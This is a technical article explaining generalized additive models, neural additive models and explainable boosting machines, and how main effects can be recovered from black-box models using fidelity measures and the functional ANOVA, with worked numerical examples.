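# Interpretable additive models and post-hoc decomposition of black-box models: how much main effects explain

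## What do an additive model and a black-box model each tell you about a feature?

An additive model makes a prediction by adding up contributions, one for each input feature. A model of house prices might add one amount for the income of the neighbourhood and another for the longitude of the house. Because each contribution depends on a single feature, it can be plotted as a curve, and the curves together make up the whole model. Large ensembles of decision trees and most neural networks combine features freely, which often makes them more accurate. An analyst who wants a curve from such a model has to estimate it afterwards from the model's predictions. Both kinds of curve plot a contribution against the feature's value, but only the additive model's predictions are computed from its curves.

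### The additive form

The general form of the model comes from Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a case with features x₁ to xₙ, and b is the intercept. Each fᵢ is a function of one feature, which *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012) calls a shape function. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is ordinary linear or logistic regression.

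The sum on the right is the score, and the link function g connects it to the expected outcome, E[y]. For a quantity such as a price, g can leave E[y] unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, which must lie between 0 and 1, while a score can be any number. The usual choice of g is therefore the log-odds, g(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Its inverse, the logistic function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts a score s back to a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

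Lou and colleagues found that, in a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, strength rose almost linearly with cement content but followed complicated curves in water content and age. A linear model would have fitted a single slope to each feature, and the slopes for water and age would have been misleading.

Some features matter only in combination, and a sum of single-feature curves has no place for that. A GA2M, short for generalized additive model plus interactions, adds terms for selected pairs:

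g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair term is a surface that a reader can inspect as a heat map. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of features, so the model keeps few of them. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths from pneumonia with 46 features, and their final model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

Constants can move between the terms of these formulas without changing any prediction. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, illustrate this with two models. The first has the score 5 + f₁ + f₁₂. The second has an intercept of 8, a curve f₁ − 1 and a surface f₁₂ − 2. Their scores agree for every case, but their plots of the first feature have different heights. To remove this ambiguity, the software centres each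 term by subtracting its average over the training data and adding that average to the intercept. A contribution of zero then means "the same as this feature's average contribution", and the intercept is the model's average score. Centring fixes only the constants, so part of a feature's curve can still be included in a pair surface. Separating the two requires a stricter rule.

The same paper gives an example of a single prediction from a hypothetical model with two features and an intercept of 0. For a case with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0.5, the first curve gives −0.36, the second gives 0.13 and the pair surface gives 0.25.

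s = 0 − 0.36 + 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.02

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.02)) ≈ 0.505

The predicted probability is therefore about 50.5%, so with a threshold of one half the model predicts the positive class. The paper prints the sum as −0.02, which would put the case in the negative class. Without the pair surface, the score would be −0.23 and the probability about 44%, so the interaction changes the predicted class in this case.

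The contributions add up on the scale of the score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the log-odds. A contribution of 0.25 multiplies the odds by e^0.25, or about 1.28, whatever the other features are, but its effect on the probability depends on them. It raises the probability from 50% to 56% if the score starts at 0, but only from 95.3% to 96.3% if the score starts at 3. A steep curve may therefore make little practical difference for cases that are already near certain.

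Relatives of the additive model had appeared earlier in the 1980s, and Hastie and Tibshirani extended the sum of curves to logistic regression, survival analysis and other models with a likelihood. Analysts traditionally fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth piecewise polynomials. In 2012 Lou and colleagues compared fitting methods on real regression and classification tasks and found that ensembles of very small decision trees did better. Their best method reduced the loss by about 5% on average compared with earlier additive models. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, then added terms for selected pairs of features. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released in *InterpretML*, is a fast implementation of that tree-based design. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in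 *Neural Additive Models*, replaced the trees with a small neural network for each feature. Later neural versions include NODE-GAM (2021) and Neural Basis Models (2022).

### Black boxes and recovered curves

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. Publishing a proprietary model removes the secrecy but not the complexity. Someone who has every weight of a neural network still cannot look up what age contributes to a prediction, because the network contains no such quantity.

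Suppose a model predicts x₁ × x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the prediction by 3 when x₂ is 3, and lowers it by 3 when x₂ is −3. Any curve for x₁ alone has to merge these cases by some rule. If both values of x₂ are equally common and the rule is to average, the curve is flat, even though x₁ affects every prediction. Real black-box models contain many such combinations. A tree ensemble creates them whenever one tree splits on several features, and a neural network mixes all its inputs in the first layer.

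An analyst can query a black-box model by feeding it cases and recording the predictions, then estimate curves from those predictions. This is a post-hoc explanation, and the curves are recovered effects. A native effect, by contrast, is a shape function that an additive model itself uses to predict. Agarwal and colleagues describe the native curves of a neural additive model as "an exact description" of how it computes a prediction. Similarly, Nori and colleagues explain that each function in an explainable boosting machine works as a lookup table, and that the model predicts by adding the entries and applying the inverse of the link function.

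An additive model has native curves, and we can also recover curves by querying it as if it were a black box. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained neural additive models and explainable boosting machines, then compared the recovered curves with the native ones. This check isn't possible for an ordinary neural network because it has no native curves.

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model, making the original unnecessary. This is hard to dispute when the black box has real interactions and the explanation consists only of single-feature curves. But the argument doesn't establish how large the error is.

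### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the closeness of an explanation to the predictions of the model it explains. Accuracy is closeness to the true outcomes. Researchers often report both as an R², which makes them easy to confuse. If F is the black box and G the explanation, then

fidelity R² = 1 − (average of (F − G)²) / (variance of F)

For the accuracy of the explanation, the true outcome y takes the place of F.

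A model that predicts better can be harder to summarise with single-feature curves. On a standard dataset of Californian house prices, Ferrere and colleagues report a predictive score of 0.81 for an ordinary neural network and 0.76 for a neural additive model. Single-feature curves recovered from each model reproduced 88% of the variance of the network's predictions and 94% of the additive model's. The missing 6% must come from the recovery procedure, because a neural additive model contains only single-feature curves.

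Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested the simplest additive explanation, a linear one. On medical insurance cost data, a neural network reached an R² of 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model trained on the same data reached 0.78. Eshbaugh then trained a second linear model to copy the network. Its fidelity to the network was 0.92, but its R² on the true costs was only 0.67, well below that of the linear model trained directly on the costs. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If all these figures came from one large sample, the two least-squares fits could differ this much only if a linear correction could remove most of the network's error, which seems unlikely.

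A second experiment by Eshbaugh, again with Californian house prices, shows this more clearly. Eshbaugh trained the network and its linear copy on districts in the middle 80% of the income range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both there and in the richest tenth. But the copy's typical error (root-mean-square error, or RMSE) was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the richest tenth, a reversal that the fidelity figures did not reveal.

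### Three things a curve may describe

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) simulated 50,000 cases from a known formula with no interactions, in which eight features mattered and two were noise. They trained an additive model and two neural networks on the data, then trained additive models to copy each network's predictions, a technique called additive distillation.

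| Model | Trained to match | Error on the true outcomes (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | the data | 0.02 |
| Large network (two layers of 512 units) | the data | 0.14 |
| Additive copy of the large network | the large network | 0.12 |
| Small network (one layer of 8 units) | the data | 0.46 |
| Additive copy of the small network | the small network | 0.46 |

The small network is a poor model of the formula, and its additive copy is wrong by the same amount. The copy's curves also differ visibly from the formula. These errors are measured against the formula, so they are only indirect evidence that the copy is faithful to the network. The evidence is still good, because the same kind of additive model matched the formula almost perfectly when it was trained on the data, so the distortions must have come from the network. The large network's copy is slightly more accurate than the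 network itself, plausibly because an additive copy cannot reproduce interactions that the network learned but the formula does not contain.

A curve for one of these features might describe the data-generating process, the fitted model, or a copy of the fitted model. For the fourth feature, the data-generating process has the term exp(−2x₄²), a bump centred on zero. The small network's response to x₄ need not be the same bump. The curve in the additive copy describes the copy exactly but the network only approximately, and it is further still from the formula. An additive model trained directly on the data is itself a fitted model, so we can read its native curves without making a copy.

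With real data, nobody knows the formula that generated the data. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) divides the difference between a recovered curve and the true relationship into two errors. Model error arises because the fitted model differs from the best possible one, and estimation error arises because the analyst computes the curve from a limited sample. Computing either error exactly would require the best possible model and unlimited data.

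Confusing a copy with a fitted model has had public consequences. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in such data. A copy could therefore predict the scores partly from race even if COMPAS never used it. High fidelity would not show whether COMPAS used race, because fidelity measures how closely the predictions match, not which features produced them.

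An additive model's own curves avoid that mistake because they describe the model exactly, but they can still be wrong about the world. Hsiao and colleagues trained an explainable boosting machine to predict where the ground spread sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model's curve for groundwater depth lowered the predicted risk at sites where the water lay less than 0.7 metres down, although shallow groundwater normally makes spreading more likely. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and the ground had spread at just 2 of them.

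A curve can match the data well and still mislead the people using it to make a decision. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. This pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and the curve is dangerous for that purpose because asthmatics who stay at home are at higher risk. Predicting the recorded deaths more accurately would not have corrected the curve. The problem was visible because asthma had its own term, which an expert can set to zero or redraw.

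## How do neural additive models and explainable boosting machines learn their curves?

A neural additive model and an explainable boosting machine without pair terms have the same formula, but they learn its curves differently. The neural additive model adjusts all the curves at once by gradient descent, while the explainable boosting machine changes one curve at a time, in thousands of small steps. This difference matters most when more than one feature could account for a pattern in the data, because the training procedure then determines which curve shows the pattern.

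### Neural additive models

In a neural additive model (NAM), each feature has its own small subnetwork, which takes only that feature's value as input and outputs the feature's contribution to the score. The subnetworks are not connected to each other, so the model cannot learn interactions between features.

The subnetworks train jointly. Suppose the outcome is a number y, the prediction is ŷ, and θₖ stands for the weights of the k-th subnetwork. After each batch of cases, training moves θₖ a small distance against the gradient of the squared error, which for one case is

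∂(ŷ − y)² / ∂θₖ = 2(ŷ − y) · ∂fₖ(xₖ) / ∂θₖ

The error ŷ − y is the same for every feature, and only the second factor depends on the subnetwork. If the prediction for a house is too low, all the curves tend to rise a little near that house's values. Updates for other houses then reverse the unwarranted rises. Agarwal and colleagues used batches of 1,024 cases and up to 1,000 passes through the data, and stopped early based on the error on held-out validation cases.

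Networks of ordinary hidden units have trouble learning sharp jumps. To show this, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 evenly spaced inputs, gave each a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels for that input. The curve that fits these labels best jumps at random from one input to the next. A network with 1,024 ordinary units had enough units to represent this curve, but after 10,000 passes through the data in small batches, it had still learned a fairly smooth one.

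Their remedy is the exp-centred (ExU) unit, which computes

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

Here b sets where the unit switches on and e^w sets how steeply it rises. Training adjusts w, and raising it by 1 multiplies the slope by about 2.7. Initial values of w are around 3 to 4, which gives slopes of roughly 20 to 55. The function f limits the output to between 0 and 1, so a unit with w = 4 climbs from 0 to 1 over an input interval of 0.018. It can therefore add a nearly vertical step in one place without changing the slope anywhere else.

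These units are optional. Agarwal and colleagues used them for two of their five datasets, with a single layer of 1,024 units per feature. For the other three, they used ordinary units in three layers of 64, 64 and 32. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the optional units made the curves jumpier but hardly changed the accuracy. The model of Californian house prices used ordinary units and still learned sharp jumps in its longitude curve near San Francisco and Los Angeles.

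A network that can jump anywhere can also fit noise, so training includes several restraints:

- **Dropout** switches off a random share of the hidden units at each step. The curves of these thinned subnetworks are jagged, but the full subnetwork behaves roughly like their average and is smoother.
- **Weight decay** penalises large weights.
- **The output penalty** adds a multiple of the average squared contribution, (1/K) Σ fₖ(xₖ)², to the loss, where K is the number of features. It keeps a contribution near zero unless the data support it.
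- **Feature dropout** switches off whole subnetworks at random, so that a model with correlated features cannot rely on only one of them.

The output penalty also spreads an effect across correlated features. Suppose two identical features must together contribute 2. Putting everything in one curve gives squared contributions of 4 + 0, while an even split gives 1 + 1, so the even split has a lower penalty for the same predictions. The tuned models of Agarwal and colleagues used the output penalty on four of the five datasets and feature dropout on only one.

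Separate training runs produce somewhat different curves. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained 20 models on different training and validation splits of the data and combined their predictions. Averaging the scores of additive models gives another additive model, whose curves are the averages of the individual curves. After training, Agarwal and colleagues centred each curve on zero.

### Explainable boosting machines

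Training an explainable boosting machine (EBM) begins with sorting each feature's values into bins. By default, a continuous feature has at most 1,024 bins with about equal numbers of cases in each, according to the *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation for the open-source software InterpretML. Each feature's curve is then a table with one entry per bin.

The model starts as a constant. For a numerical outcome this is the average, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is the log-odds of the share of positive cases. In the earthquake data of Hsiao and colleagues, the ground spread at 3,055 of 7,291 sites, so the starting score would be about −0.33. Training then repeats four steps:

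1. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the outcomes and the current predictions.
2. Fit a very small decision tree to the residuals, using one feature only.
3. Multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate and add it to that feature's table.
4. Move to the next feature.

A round is complete when every feature has had its turn.

InterpretML's *EBM Internals* has a dataset small enough to work through by hand, with three cases and two features, a country and a number. The cases are (Peru, 7), (Fiji, 8) and (Peru, 9), with outcomes 450, 550 and 350. We assume a learning rate of 0.1 and a single cut per tree.

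The average outcome is 450, so the residuals start at 0, +100 and −100. The country tree separates Fiji, with a mean residual of +100, from Peru, with a mean of −50. The algorithm adds one tenth of each mean to the country table, +10 for Fiji and −5 for Peru, which leaves residuals of 5, 90 and −95.

The tree for the number can cut at 7.5 or 8.5. The cut at 8.5 reduces the squared error far more, because it separates 5 and 90 from −95. The means on its two sides are 47.5 and −95, so the entries for 7 and 8 rise by 4.75 and the entry for 9 falls by 9.5. After the first round, the residuals are 0.25, 85.25 and −85.5. The next two rounds follow the same steps.

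| After round | Fiji | Peru | 7 and 8 | 9 | Predictions for the three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10.0 | −5.0 | +4.8 | −9.5 | 449.8, 464.8, 435.5 |
| 2 | +18.5 | −9.3 | +8.8 | −17.6 | 449.5, 477.3, 423.1 |
| 3 | +25.8 | −12.9 | +12.3 | −24.6 | 449.4, 488.1, 412.5 |

If the number had gone first, Fiji's first entry would have been +9.5 instead of +10, a difference of 5%. With a learning rate of 0.04, the difference would be 2%. The algorithm takes such small steps so that the order of the features hardly matters.

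Each tree uses only one feature, so all the trees for a feature add up to a single function of it:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = η · (hᵢ¹(xᵢ) + hᵢ²(xᵢ) + … + hᵢᵏ(xᵢ))

Here η is the learning rate and hᵢᵗ is the tree for feature i in round t. A tree with one cut produces only one step, but the sum of thousands of them can produce any pattern of steps that the bins allow. After adding the trees into the feature's lookup table, the software can discard them.

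With a very small learning rate, the rounds above would end at +66.7 for Fiji, −33.3 for Peru, +33.3 for both 7 and 8, and −66.7 for 9. These entries reproduce all three outcomes exactly. But the finished model in *EBM Internals* has +84.6 for Fiji, −42.3 for Peru, and +42.3, +15.4 and −57.7 for 7, 8 and 9, and it reproduces them exactly too. In fact, for any number a, the following tables fit perfectly:

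Fiji 2a, Peru −a; 7: a, 8: 100 − 2a, 9: a − 100

With a = 0, the country has no effect. Because Fiji occurs only with the number 8, the data cannot determine a, and its value depends on the training procedure. The software's default procedure differs from the plain rounds worked here, so the models also differ on new cases. For the unseen combination (Fiji, 9), the hand-worked model predicts 450 and the software's model predicts 477. Real features seldom overlap this completely, but strongly correlated features create a milder form of the same problem.

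The software repeats the whole procedure on several random subsets of the data, called outer bags, and averages the resulting tables. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives a default of 14 bags. Each bag holds out 15% of the cases, and boosting stops when the error on them has not improved for 100 rounds. Averaging smooths the curves, and the spread between bags provides error bars. An optional second level, inner bagging, is off by default because the recommended 20 inner bags would make training about 20 times slower.

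### From round-robin to greedy boosting

InterpretML's EBMs visited the features in strict rotation by default until version 0.5.1, released in February 2024. Descriptions of EBMs usually present the training this way, and the project's own overview, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, still does. It argues that taking turns reduces the problems caused by correlated features.

In *Some hyperparameter questions* on GitHub, a maintainer of the software explains that strict rotation tended to overfit some features and underfit others. Some of the jaggedness in EBM curves apparently came from continuing to boost a feature that needed no more steps. The newer procedure keeps an estimate of how much a step on each feature would reduce the error, called the feature's gain, and takes most of its steps on the features with the largest gains. With the current defaults, a model with 20 features takes about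 200 of these greedy steps, then sweeps through all 20 features to update their gains without changing the curves.

InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* describes a second change. The first trees now cut at random points, which gives each curve a smooth basic shape. Later trees use the best cuts and add any sharp steps that remain.

Hsiao and colleagues trained their earthquake model with version 0.5.0, the last before these changes. Almost all of their settings differ from the current defaults for yes-or-no outcomes.

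| Setting | Version 0.5.0, as Hsiao and colleagues used it | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of feature | strict rotation | largest gain |
| Early rounds with random cuts | none | 75 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Maximum leaves per tree | 3 | 2 |
| Maximum rounds | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Rounds without improvement before stopping | 50 | 100 |

Such choices, including the number of leaves, are unsettled. In the GitHub discussion, the maintainer recommends three leaves and calls two "pretty bad actually". The current documentation recommends two for smooth relationships and three for features with many sharp transitions.

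Two people can therefore fit an EBM to the same data with default settings and get different curves if their software versions differ, as the documentation warns. Greedy steps might also divide an effect between correlated features less evenly than rotation did, because the feature with the larger gain is updated first.

### How pairs enter

An EBM adds pair terms after it has finished the single-feature curves. According to Caruana's (2020) tutorial slides, it fits the main effects, freezes them, computes the residuals, ranks the possible pairs, and then uses boosting to fit as many pairs as the user wants.

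Lou and colleagues began with a more thorough procedure. It would fit a surface for every remaining pair, add the best one, refit the whole model and start again. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so this is far too slow. Their shortcut, called FAST, judges a pair by a very crude surface. It makes one cut on each feature, so that the cuts form a cross and divide the cases into four cells, and it predicts the mean residual in each cell. The squared error then falls by

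Σ (sum of residuals in the cell)² / (number of cases in the cell)

where the sum runs over the four cells. FAST tries every possible cross for a pair and scores the pair by the largest reduction. It is quick because one pass through the data can fill a table of running totals, from which the sums for any cross follow in a few operations.

Suppose an outcome is 1 when two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The best additive model, −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, explains two thirds of the variance, even though the outcome depends on the combination. The residuals are +0.25 when the features agree and −0.25 when they differ. Cutting each feature between 0 and 1 puts each combination in its own cell and removes the remaining error, so this pair would rank high.

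Boosting the selected pairs requires a slightly more flexible tree, which makes one cut on the first feature and then a separate cut on the second feature on each side. The algorithm chooses all three cuts together and also tries the features in the opposite order. An ordinary decision tree would choose its first cut without considering the later ones, and that choice would be close to random because the main effects have already removed everything that a cut on a single feature could explain.

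Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 cases generated from a known formula with 11 interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of them at the top and placed the last, a weak interaction, below a pair that does not interact. Fitting the model and ranking the pairs took about ten seconds, while the slowest of the accurate alternatives took almost a week. On a larger problem with 100 features and 1,000 interactions, many involving more than two features, FAST needed about a million cases to produce a reasonably good ranking.

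The ranking seems to matter on real data. On a physics dataset with 78 features, Lou and colleagues added 1,000 feature pairs to a model with an error rate of 28.83%. Random pairs lowered the error rate only to 28.82%, while the pairs FAST chose lowered it to 28.20%.

Fitting the main effects first favours simple explanations, because a pair enters only if it explains part of what the single-feature curves leave over. This can hide an interaction when features are correlated. If x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, the product x₁ × x₂ is nearly x₁², and the first stage will fit most of it as a U-shaped curve. The curves are then frozen, so the pair surface can only add a correction. The surface may also absorb some main effect, which purification can move back into the curves.

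FAST can also overlook a strong interaction whose pattern is too fine for one cross. For example, if residuals alternate between +1 and −1 like a four-by-four chessboard, with equally many cases in each square, the pattern is purely an interaction between two features. A suitable surface would explain all of the variance, but the best single cross explains only a ninth, because the positive and negative squares nearly cancel in most large regions. Some interactions among three features leave no trace in any pair, so FAST cannot detect them.

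The opposite error is to select a pair that does not interact. If x₁ and x₂ interact and x₆ is correlated with x₁, then x₂ and x₆ also appear to interact. Lou and colleagues simulated this with correlations of 0.5 and 0.95 between x₁ and x₆, and gave the top 20 pairs to the boosting stage. The false pair's weight shrank quickly during boosting because the surface for the true pair explained the same residuals better. This correction works only if the true pair is also selected.

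Users can set the number of pairs, and the default has grown. In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell fitted a default model to insurance data with 85 features and got 77 pairs. The current default for yes-or-no outcomes is three times the number of features, which would give 255 pairs here. InterpretML suggests including more pairs than one wants and then dropping the less important ones. Users who want only a few heat maps will usually have to lower the default.

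### Steps, slopes and sparse data

An EBM's finished curve is a series of flat steps, because every value in a bin has the same table entry. A NAM's curve is continuous, although it can be steep enough to look like a step in a plot. An EBM can therefore jump exactly at a threshold, such as a blood pressure at which doctors begin treatment, but needs many small steps to approximate a gradual slope. A NAM with ordinary units fits gradual slopes easily but tends to round off jumps.

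The shapes also differ beyond the range of the training data. The outermost bins of an EBM extend to infinity, so in the dataset from *EBM Internals* a value of 9,000 gets the same entry as 9. A subnetwork of ordinary units continues in a straight line, so its contribution can grow without limit. A single layer of capped ExU units eventually levels off because each unit's output settles at 0 or 1.

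Within the range of the training data, both methods become unreliable where cases are few. An EBM's bins hold roughly equal numbers of cases, so they are wide in sparse regions, and one entry may cover a broad range of values. Its trees can also isolate a small group, since a leaf needs only four cases by default. An EBM can therefore easily learn a distinct step from a few unusual cases, as in the groundwater curve of Hsiao and colleagues. In a NAM, neighbouring values share the same weights, so the curve in a sparse region depends partly on the data around it. That can suppress an isolated step, but the curve may also drift, often in different directions for different members of an ensemble. Agarwal and colleagues plot all the members' curves over shading that shows where the data lie. In their intensive-care model, the curves vary much more where there are few patients.

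Filling in missing values can distort a curve. In the same model, the curve for a measure of how well the lungs transfer oxygen to the blood drops suddenly at 332. Most patients had no measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Doctors often skip this test for patients whose lungs seem healthy, so the drop reflects the lower risk of unmeasured patients. If the analyst leaves the gaps unfilled, an EBM gives missing values a separate table entry, which would show the lower risk without distorting the curve.

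Training times are hard to compare because they depend on the hardware and on how many models the analyst averages. Agarwal and colleagues see an advantage in NAMs needing only 2 to 100 networks, whereas accurate tree-based models need millions of trees. The EBM defaults do allow that many. With 10 features, 14 bags and the maximum of 50,000 rounds, the main effects alone could involve 7 million trees, though training normally stops much earlier. But each tree is tiny and is merged into the table, so the number of trees affects only training time. The InterpretML project reports that an EBM can train on 100 million cases in several hours. NAMs can be trained on graphics processors, which Agarwal and colleagues used for all their neural networks.

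### Variants and current software

*GAMI-Net*, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds feature pairs to a neural additive model. It first trains one subnetwork per feature and removes those that contribute little. It then ranks pairs with FAST, trains a two-input subnetwork for each selected pair, and prunes again. Finally, it trains all the remaining subnetworks together, so the single-feature curves can still change after the pairs are added, whereas an EBM freezes these curves before adding pairs.

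*NODE-GAM*, by Chang and colleagues (2021), replaces the subnetworks with soft decision trees. An ordinary tree sends each case entirely to one side of a cut, so shifting the cut slightly usually changes nothing, and gradient descent cannot adjust it. A soft tree divides cases near the cut between the two sides, so gradient descent can move the cut gradually. Each tree uses one feature, or two in the version with pairs. The curves can jump, like an EBM's, but are trained jointly.

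Neural basis models, by Radenovic and colleagues (2022), share one network among all the features. The network takes a single number and outputs a set of basis functions h₁ to h_B, and each feature's curve is a weighted sum of them:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ_B h_B(xᵢ)

Only the weights aᵢ₁ to aᵢ_B are specific to feature i, so the model has far fewer parameters when there are many features. With 100 features and hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, separate subnetworks have about 640,000 parameters in total. One shared network with the same hidden layers and 100 basis functions has about 20,000, including the weights for each feature.

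Agarwal and colleagues had already shared subnetworks, but between outcomes instead of features. They simulated six related outcomes that depended on the same three features, with 2,500 training cases. A model that could combine the same subnetworks differently for each outcome had an average squared error 34% lower than separate models did. Standard EBM software has no equivalent, because each table belongs to a single outcome.

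The main implementation of EBMs is the Python package interpret, and InterpretML (2026) released version 0.7.7 in March 2026 with faster predictions. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* lists a February 2026 release of the official R package. Greenwell found that the R version lacked regression and plots of pairs, and in 2025 wrote the ebm package, which gives R users access to the full Python version. AutoGluon, a library that automates the choice of models, also includes EBMs. Agarwal and colleagues published code for NAMs with their paper, and GAMI-Net, NODE-GAM and neural basis models each have a separate research codebase.

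## What is the main effect of a feature that also interacts with others?

Take a model that predicts F = x₁ + x₁·x₂. It seems natural to call x₁ the main effect and x₁·x₂ the interaction. But for any number c, the same function is also

F = (1 + c)·x₁ + x₁·(x₂ − c)

With c = 0, the curve for x₁ rises with a slope of 1. With c = −1, the curve is flat and the pair surface x₁·(x₂ + 1) is the whole model. With c = −2, the curve falls. Every version gives the same prediction for every case, so we can't use accuracy or fidelity to choose between them. *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid, 2024) uses the version with c = −0.5 to show that a decomposition needs further assumptions. If the two features are uncorrelated and both average zero, centring doesn't settle the choice either, because all these curves and surfaces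 already average zero.

The curves can even contradict each other. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give an example with two yes-or-no features, where the score is +0.25 when the features differ and −0.25 when they agree. All four of these models produce it:

| Version | Intercept | Curve for each feature (at 0, at 1) | Pair term |
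|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | −1 if both features are 1 |
| B | −0.75 | +0.25, −0.25 | +1 if at least one feature is 1 |
| C | −0.25 | 0, 0 | +0.5 if the features differ |
| D | 0 | 0, 0 | +0.25 if they differ, −0.25 if they agree |

A reader of version A would conclude that each feature raises the score by 0.5, while a reader of version B would conclude that each lowers it by 0.5. Lengerich and colleagues point out in the 2020 published version of their paper that a general preference for main effects over interactions would rule out C and D but give no basis for choosing between A and B.

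### A rule based on averages

The usual rule is the functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance. Wassily Hoeffding introduced it in 1948 for independent features, which is the simplest case. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, give its terms as

f₀ = E[F]

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[F | xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[F | xᵢ, xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

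Here E[F | xᵢ] is the average prediction over all cases with a given value of xᵢ. To find the main effect of age at 60, for example, we average the predictions for 60-year-olds and subtract the overall average. To find a pair effect, we average the predictions for cases with a given pair of values, then subtract the two main effects and the overall average. For interactions of three or more features, we likewise subtract the terms for every smaller subset of those features.

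For F = x₁ + x₁·x₂, write m₁ and m₂ for the averages of the two features. The rule then gives

f₁ = (1 + m₂)(x₁ − m₁)

f₂ = m₁(x₂ − m₂)

f₁₂ = (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂)

So the slope for x₁ is 1 if x₂ averages 0, and 3 if x₂ averages 2. The second feature also has a main effect unless m₁ is zero, although it doesn't appear on its own in the original formula.

Each term averages to zero over any one of its features. With independent features, this makes all the terms uncorrelated, so the variance of the predictions splits exactly:

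Var(F) = Σ Var(fᵢ) + Σ Var(fᵢⱼ) + …

Each term's Sobol index is its variance divided by Var(F), and the indices add up to 1. The constant and the main effects together form the additive function closest to F in mean squared error. The main effects' share of the variance is therefore the highest fidelity R² that any sum of single-feature curves can reach.

### AND and exclusive-or

The earlier example for FAST, an outcome that is 1 only when two yes-or-no features are both 1, is the AND function. If each feature is again 1 half the time, independently of the other, the output is 1 in one of four equally common cases, so its mean is 0.25. The average output is 0.5 when x₁ is 1 and 0 when x₁ is 0, so the main effect of x₁ is +0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. By symmetry, x₂ has the same main effect. The interaction is what is left of the output after subtracting the mean and both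 main effects.

| x₁, x₂ | Mean | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

Each of the three effects is always 0.25 in size, so each has a variance of 0.0625. The variance of the output is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, three times as much. Main effects account for two thirds of it, the same share that the best additive model explained in the FAST example.

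The OR function has a mean of 0.75, the same main effects as AND, and the same interaction with its signs reversed. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that AND and OR are both exclusive-or with main effects added, rather than two kinds of interaction.

Exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of its two features, x₁ and x₂, is 1. Its average output is 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same holds for x₂, so both main effects are zero. The interaction is ±0.5 and accounts for all the variance. The best additive explanation therefore predicts 0.5 for every case.

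### The same function with different data

These shares depend on both the function and the data. Suppose x₁ is now 1 in 90% of cases, while x₂ is still 1 half the time. The same AND function then outputs 0.9 on average when x₂ is 1 and 0 when x₂ is 0, so the main effect of x₂ has a range of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The range is larger because x₁ is 1 in most cases, and in those cases x₂ alone decides the output.

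| Function | P(x₁ = 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| AND | 0.9 | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| Exclusive-or | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | 0.9 | 0% | 64% | 36% |

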